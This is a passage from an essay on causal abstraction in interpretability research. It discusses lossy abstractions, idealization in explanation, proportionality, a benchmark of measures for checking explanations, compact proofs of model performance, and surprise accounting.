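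When we approximate a low-level system and then abstract it, the abstraction map can magnify the error. In the four-input network, for example, changing $Y$ from 0 to 0.01 turns a "yes" into a "no". We can think of the ideal gas law as derived in this order, by pretending that molecules collide without friction and then replacing their average energy with a temperature. If we instead abstract exactly and then approximate the high-level model, the error is at most the error of that approximation.

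### When one intervention covers several

These measures assume that each high-level intervention has a definite correct result to compare with the model's prediction. A lossy abstraction can violate this assumption by merging low-level states that have different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of a nutritionist who adds HDL and LDL cholesterol together. HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect.

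Their main example has two insurance companies with equal numbers of customers and three plans, two of them cheap.

| Plan | Price | Chance that a claim succeeds | Share of company 1's customers | Share of company 2's customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | Cheap | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | Expensive | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A data scientist wants to describe plans only as "cheap" or "expensive". The usual definitions of abstraction don't allow this, because plans 1 and 2 are both cheap but have very different effects. Xia and Bareinboim allow it by splitting the plan into a visible part, its price, and a hidden part, the specific cheap plan. The high-level model keeps the visible part and treats the hidden part as random. They call the result a *projected abstraction*.

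Giving someone a cheap plan now means drawing one at random in the proportions in which their company sells them. At company 1, four out of five cheap plans are plan 1, so a claim succeeds with probability

$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1=0.74.$$

At company 2, the probability is 0.26, and across both companies it is 0.5.

In the low-level system, the company affects claims only through the plan. In the high-level model, which merges the two cheap plans, the company also affects claims directly, because knowing the company helps to predict which cheap plan someone has. Merging them reduces the number of plans from three to two but increases the number of connections from two to three, so it doesn't clearly make the model simpler.

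Xia and Bareinboim's answer of 50 per cent is exact only as the average result if people received cheap plans in today's proportions. For a customer choosing between plans 1 and 2, it is wrong by 40 percentage points whichever plan they choose. The answer also changes with the proportions. If company 2 stopped selling plan 2, the company's figure for cheap plans would jump from 26 to 90 per cent, although neither plan had changed. Xia and Bareinboim note that such a projection isn't unique, since one can choose other proportions for the hidden part. Readers of the high-level model therefore need to know which proportions its maker used.

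### The case for tolerating errors

Some philosophers argue that a false assumption can make an explanation better. The draft paper *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (King, 2025) reviews this debate and distinguishes *abstraction*, which leaves out true details, from *idealization*, which introduces something false. Carl Hempel held that the statements in an explanation must be true. Ernan McMullin allowed idealizations, such as the assumption that a falling ball meets no air resistance, if scientists could gradually remove them to describe the real system.

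Catherine Elgin goes further in *True Enough* (2017), arguing that a "felicitous falsehood" can advance understanding by drawing attention to a feature of the real system. For example, real gas molecules have size and attract each other, but imagining a gas whose molecules don't makes it easy to see how pressure depends on temperature and volume. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that explanations cite causal patterns, and that false assumptions help by setting aside everything that would obscure the pattern. On her view, scientists needn't replace these assumptions when they learn more.

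King defends a weaker claim. If a detailed model explains something, a more abstract version also explains it, as long as we made that version by removing detail and can still derive the same result from it. For example, we can ignore the mass of a pendulum's string if the detailed model shows that the mass makes no difference to what we want to explain. Researchers can check this condition more easily for a neural network than for most natural systems, because they have the full low-level model. But meeting the condition shows only that the simpler model is an acceptable substitute for the detailed one, not that it is better.

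Geiger and colleagues describe a network that matches the three-gate circuit except that it treats one pair of unequal objects as equal. They suggest that the three-gate circuit may explain more than an exact model with an extra gate for that pair. This could be true if the larger system tends to correct the wrong answer, or if simpler algorithms generally predict better.

Their argument also concerns what it means for a network to represent something. We can say the network *misrepresents* the two objects as equal only if we judge it by the original circuit. Under the exact model, the network does what the new gate requires, so it makes no mistake.

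Description length favours the exact model over the original circuit here, when measured with a two-part code that adds the length of a model to the length of its exceptions. Suppose there are ten kinds of object, and the network wrongly treats a star followed by a moon as a match when they are the second pair. This affects 100 of the 10,000 possible inputs. Adding "or a star followed by a moon" to the second gate makes the model exact and takes about 7 bits, enough to pick out one pair from a hundred. Keeping the original gate and listing the 100 exceptions takes about 800 bits.

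To justify calling the exception an error, researchers instead have to predict that it will disappear while the three gates remain. They could test this by training the network for longer, or by training others from different random starting weights. If the prediction holds, the original circuit was the better guide to what would happen. If the exception persists, anyone who relies on the original circuit will keep getting one input in a hundred wrong.

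### The case against losing relevant detail

Woodward's version of proportionality instead holds that, other things being equal, a stated cause should ideally preserve everything that the effect depends on. Kinney and Lombrozo object in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* that this rules out lossy compression even when nobody needs the lost information. For example, if one brand of cigarettes is slightly more dangerous than the others, proportionality favours a variable that distinguishes the brands, even for someone who won't smoke any of them.

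Woodward thinks that how people reason is evidence about how they should. Kinney and Lombrozo therefore ask him either to explain why people are wrong to discard such details, deny that they do, name another virtue that makes up for the loss, or change the rule. Simplicity is the obvious candidate for that virtue, but they doubt that Woodward would accept it, because he distinguishes the simplicity of a description from the kind that might help us choose between competing hypotheses.

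Whether a simpler model is better depends partly on how much information it loses. Kinney and Lombrozo discuss a proposed measure of proportionality, the average amount of information that interventions on the cause carry about the effect. Suppose the risk of lung cancer is 1 per cent for non-smokers, 16 per cent for smokers of the worst brand and 15 per cent for other smokers. If half the interventions prevent smoking and the rest are divided equally between the worst brand and the others, ignoring the brand loses about 0.1 per cent of the information. In the insurance example, with plans weighted by how many customers have them, merging the two cheap plans reduces the information from 0.41 to 0.15 bits, a loss of 64 per cent.

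Woodward replied in a comment on the article that he had been thinking of cases such as a thin gas, where temperature and pressure preserve practically all the relevant information, so no trade-off is needed. Where more of it is lost, he finds it plausible that people trade proportionality against other things. Some of these are widely shared aims, such as having a generalization that applies to more situations. Others are practical limits, such as the effort of gathering or remembering information. He doubts that there is one correct way to weigh these against proportionality, and adds that if everyone weighs them differently, it isn't very illuminating to say that each person maximises their own utility.

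The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Both can accept that the cheap-plan variable hides something a customer needs, and that the smoker's brand rarely matters. They differ over whether a rule could set the acceptable loss without mentioning anyone's aims. The examples suggest that no rule could. For example, an insurance regulator who wants to know only how many claims will succeed next year could safely use the cheap-plan variable if the companies kept selling the plans in the same proportions.

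### Ten systems with known explanations

A person who accepts some loss of accuracy still needs to detect errors that they didn't choose to accept. A benchmark from Méloux and colleagues tests which measures can do this. Its ten systems include a simulated gas, predators and prey, a network of genes, a transformer compiled from a known program, and the MOS 6502 processor. The researchers wanted a measure to give valid explanations an error of at most 0.10 and invalid ones at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1.

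They sorted the measures into four families.

| Family | What the measures compare | Did they reliably detect invalid explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Outputs when the system runs normally | No |
| Functional | How outputs respond to changes in inputs | No |
| Information-theoretic | What information the internal states contain | No |
| Causal | Results of interventions, including internal ones | Some did |

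Several observational measures, such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria and description length, reward a good fit and penalise complexity. The penalty doesn't solve the basic problem with observational measures, which is that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. If two explanations predict the same outputs, these measures favour the shorter one, even if that means choosing the even-number rule over the three-gate circuit.

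Some causal measures also failed. Méloux and colleagues built six small test cases with flaws that are hard to detect from ordinary behaviour. Interchange intervention accuracy found only two of the six, and one of its weaknesses is that it compares outputs and doesn't check the variables in between. Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, found all six. In simplified form, it is

$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_{i,\,u}\Big[d\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i,u)),\ \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)},u)\big)\Big].$$

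This uses the same components as the error that Beckers and colleagues define, but it averages over interventions as well as circumstances, and it includes interventions on low-level variables that the abstraction map leaves out. An explanation that omits a variable implies that the variable doesn't affect the behaviour, and the only way to check this is to change the variable and see whether the behaviour changes.

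Two of the six test cases show why this check is necessary. In one of them, the invalid explanation leaves out a hidden common cause. The check raised this explanation's error from near 0, as if it were valid, to near 1. The evidence comes mainly from these small cases, because only two of the ten main systems have any omitted variables. In another test case, the check sometimes pushed a system into states that it would never reach by itself, which made a valid explanation look worse.

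The short model of the heated room would fail this check. If a tester leaves the window open in half of the trials, the model's average error rises from 0.2 to 5 degrees. The test correctly shows that the window affects the temperature, but the tenant is also right that it seldom makes a difference. A researcher who wants to know how the system works needs the test result, while someone affected by the model's mistakes needs to know how often they will occur.

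Averages are also easier to estimate by sampling than worst cases. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of interventions needed to detect a wrong explanation depends on how rarely it fails, not on the size of the system. Thirty interventions were enough on most of their systems, but they would have a 97 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs in one case out of a thousand. A 95 per cent chance of finding such a failure would take about 3,000 interventions. A low measured error is therefore weak evidence that a model has no rare but serious failures.

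The causal abstraction error doesn't account for complexity. Méloux and colleagues leave the question of which valid abstractions are also good explanations to future work.

### Can accuracy and simplicity share a currency?

One person making one decision can compare a model's mistakes with the effort of using it by valuing both in money. Suppose checking the window takes the tenant a minute a day, which she values at 20p, and always saves her seedlings. If an open window kills £5 worth of seedlings, ignoring it costs her an average of 10p a day, so the short model is better. If it kills £50 worth, ignoring it costs £1 a day, so the longer model is better. The simpler model is better when its mistakes cost less than the extra effort of using the longer one. But these costs vary between tenants, and a researcher who publishes a model doesn't know who will use it.

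Simplicity and accuracy can both be measured in bits, a unit that doesn't depend on a particular decision. The two-part code does this, but it counts the length of the list of exceptions, not the harm they do, so an error that kills the seedlings adds no more bits than one that makes the room slightly stuffy.

#### Compact proofs

The Compact Proofs method instead measures simplicity by the computation needed to check a proof of a network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then tried 102 proof strategies.

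There are $64^4$, or nearly 17 million, lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to use facts about the mechanism, for example that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. The proof then only needs to check how well each part of the network performs its step and allow for the largest error each part could make.

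Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism led to tighter guarantees. But their method doesn't put length and accuracy on a common scale, so it doesn't determine whether to prefer a shorter proof with a weaker guarantee or a longer proof with a tighter one.

The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern, which accumulate over the course of a proof. Suppose the right answer wins by a margin of 5 units, and a hundred leftover terms can each shift that margin by 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them shifting it the wrong way, for a total of 10, so it can't guarantee the right answer. But if the directions are random and independent, the total shift will typically be about 1, and the network will almost always be right. Worst-case and average error conflict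 here too, so an explanation can be simple and nearly always correct without leading to a useful proof.

#### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that studies how to make AI systems safe, has proposed a standard that allows such errors to count as random. Jacob Hilton described it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The idea is to ask how surprising a network's behaviour is, and how much of the surprise an explanation removes:

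$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise left once we accept it}.$$

Both terms are in bits, and a lower total is better. An explanation's total is higher if it relies on facts about the network that would themselves be unlikely coincidences.

Suppose a circuit with ten inputs outputs 1 in all 1,024 cases. If we expected each output to be like a coin flip, the outputs would contain 1,024 bits of surprise. We then notice that the last gate is an "or" gate, which outputs 1 unless both its inputs are 0. Specifying this takes 4 bits if the gate could have been any of 16 kinds. With random inputs, an "or" gate outputs 1 three-quarters of the time, so each case now has only 0.415 bits of surprise. Finally, we notice that one of the gate's inputs is always the opposite of the other. Specifying this takes another 6 bits if 64 wires could have been connected there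 and only one of them carries the opposite value. The gate must then always output 1, so no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| The last gate is "or" | 4 | 425 | 429 |
| The last gate is "or", and its inputs are opposites | 10 | 0 | 10 |

This resembles the two-part code, but the bits here measure how unlikely the facts were, not the length of their description. Unlike a compact proof, an explanation can score well without guaranteeing anything. It can treat the hundred leftover terms as coin flips and conclude that the network will almost certainly be right. That conclusion is wrong if the terms tend to point the same way. Pointing this out improves the explanation by adding a fact it had missed.

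#### What these measures leave out about readers

Neither method requires a person to understand the result. A computer can check a compact proof, so the proof is measured by the number of computing steps needed to check it, which may have little to do with how hard it is to read. For example, a proof may be short because it uses an inequality that few people know. A person may also understand a network well enough to answer what-if questions about it without being able to prove anything.

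Surprise accounting has a similar gap, because it measures surprise against a fixed starting assumption, such as that all 64 possible wires were equally likely. An electrical engineer who often sees a signal combined with its opposite would be less surprised by it than a beginner, and would need less explanation. The Alignment Research Center doesn't require its explanations to be human-readable, since it wants computers to find and use them automatically.

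Researchers could account for readers' effort by measuring how long people take to answer what-if questions and how often they answer correctly. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, new concepts slowed readers down more than repeated terms did, so a model that is ten bits shorter because it introduces a new concept might still take longer to use. The measure would have to specify who the readers are and which questions they need to answer.
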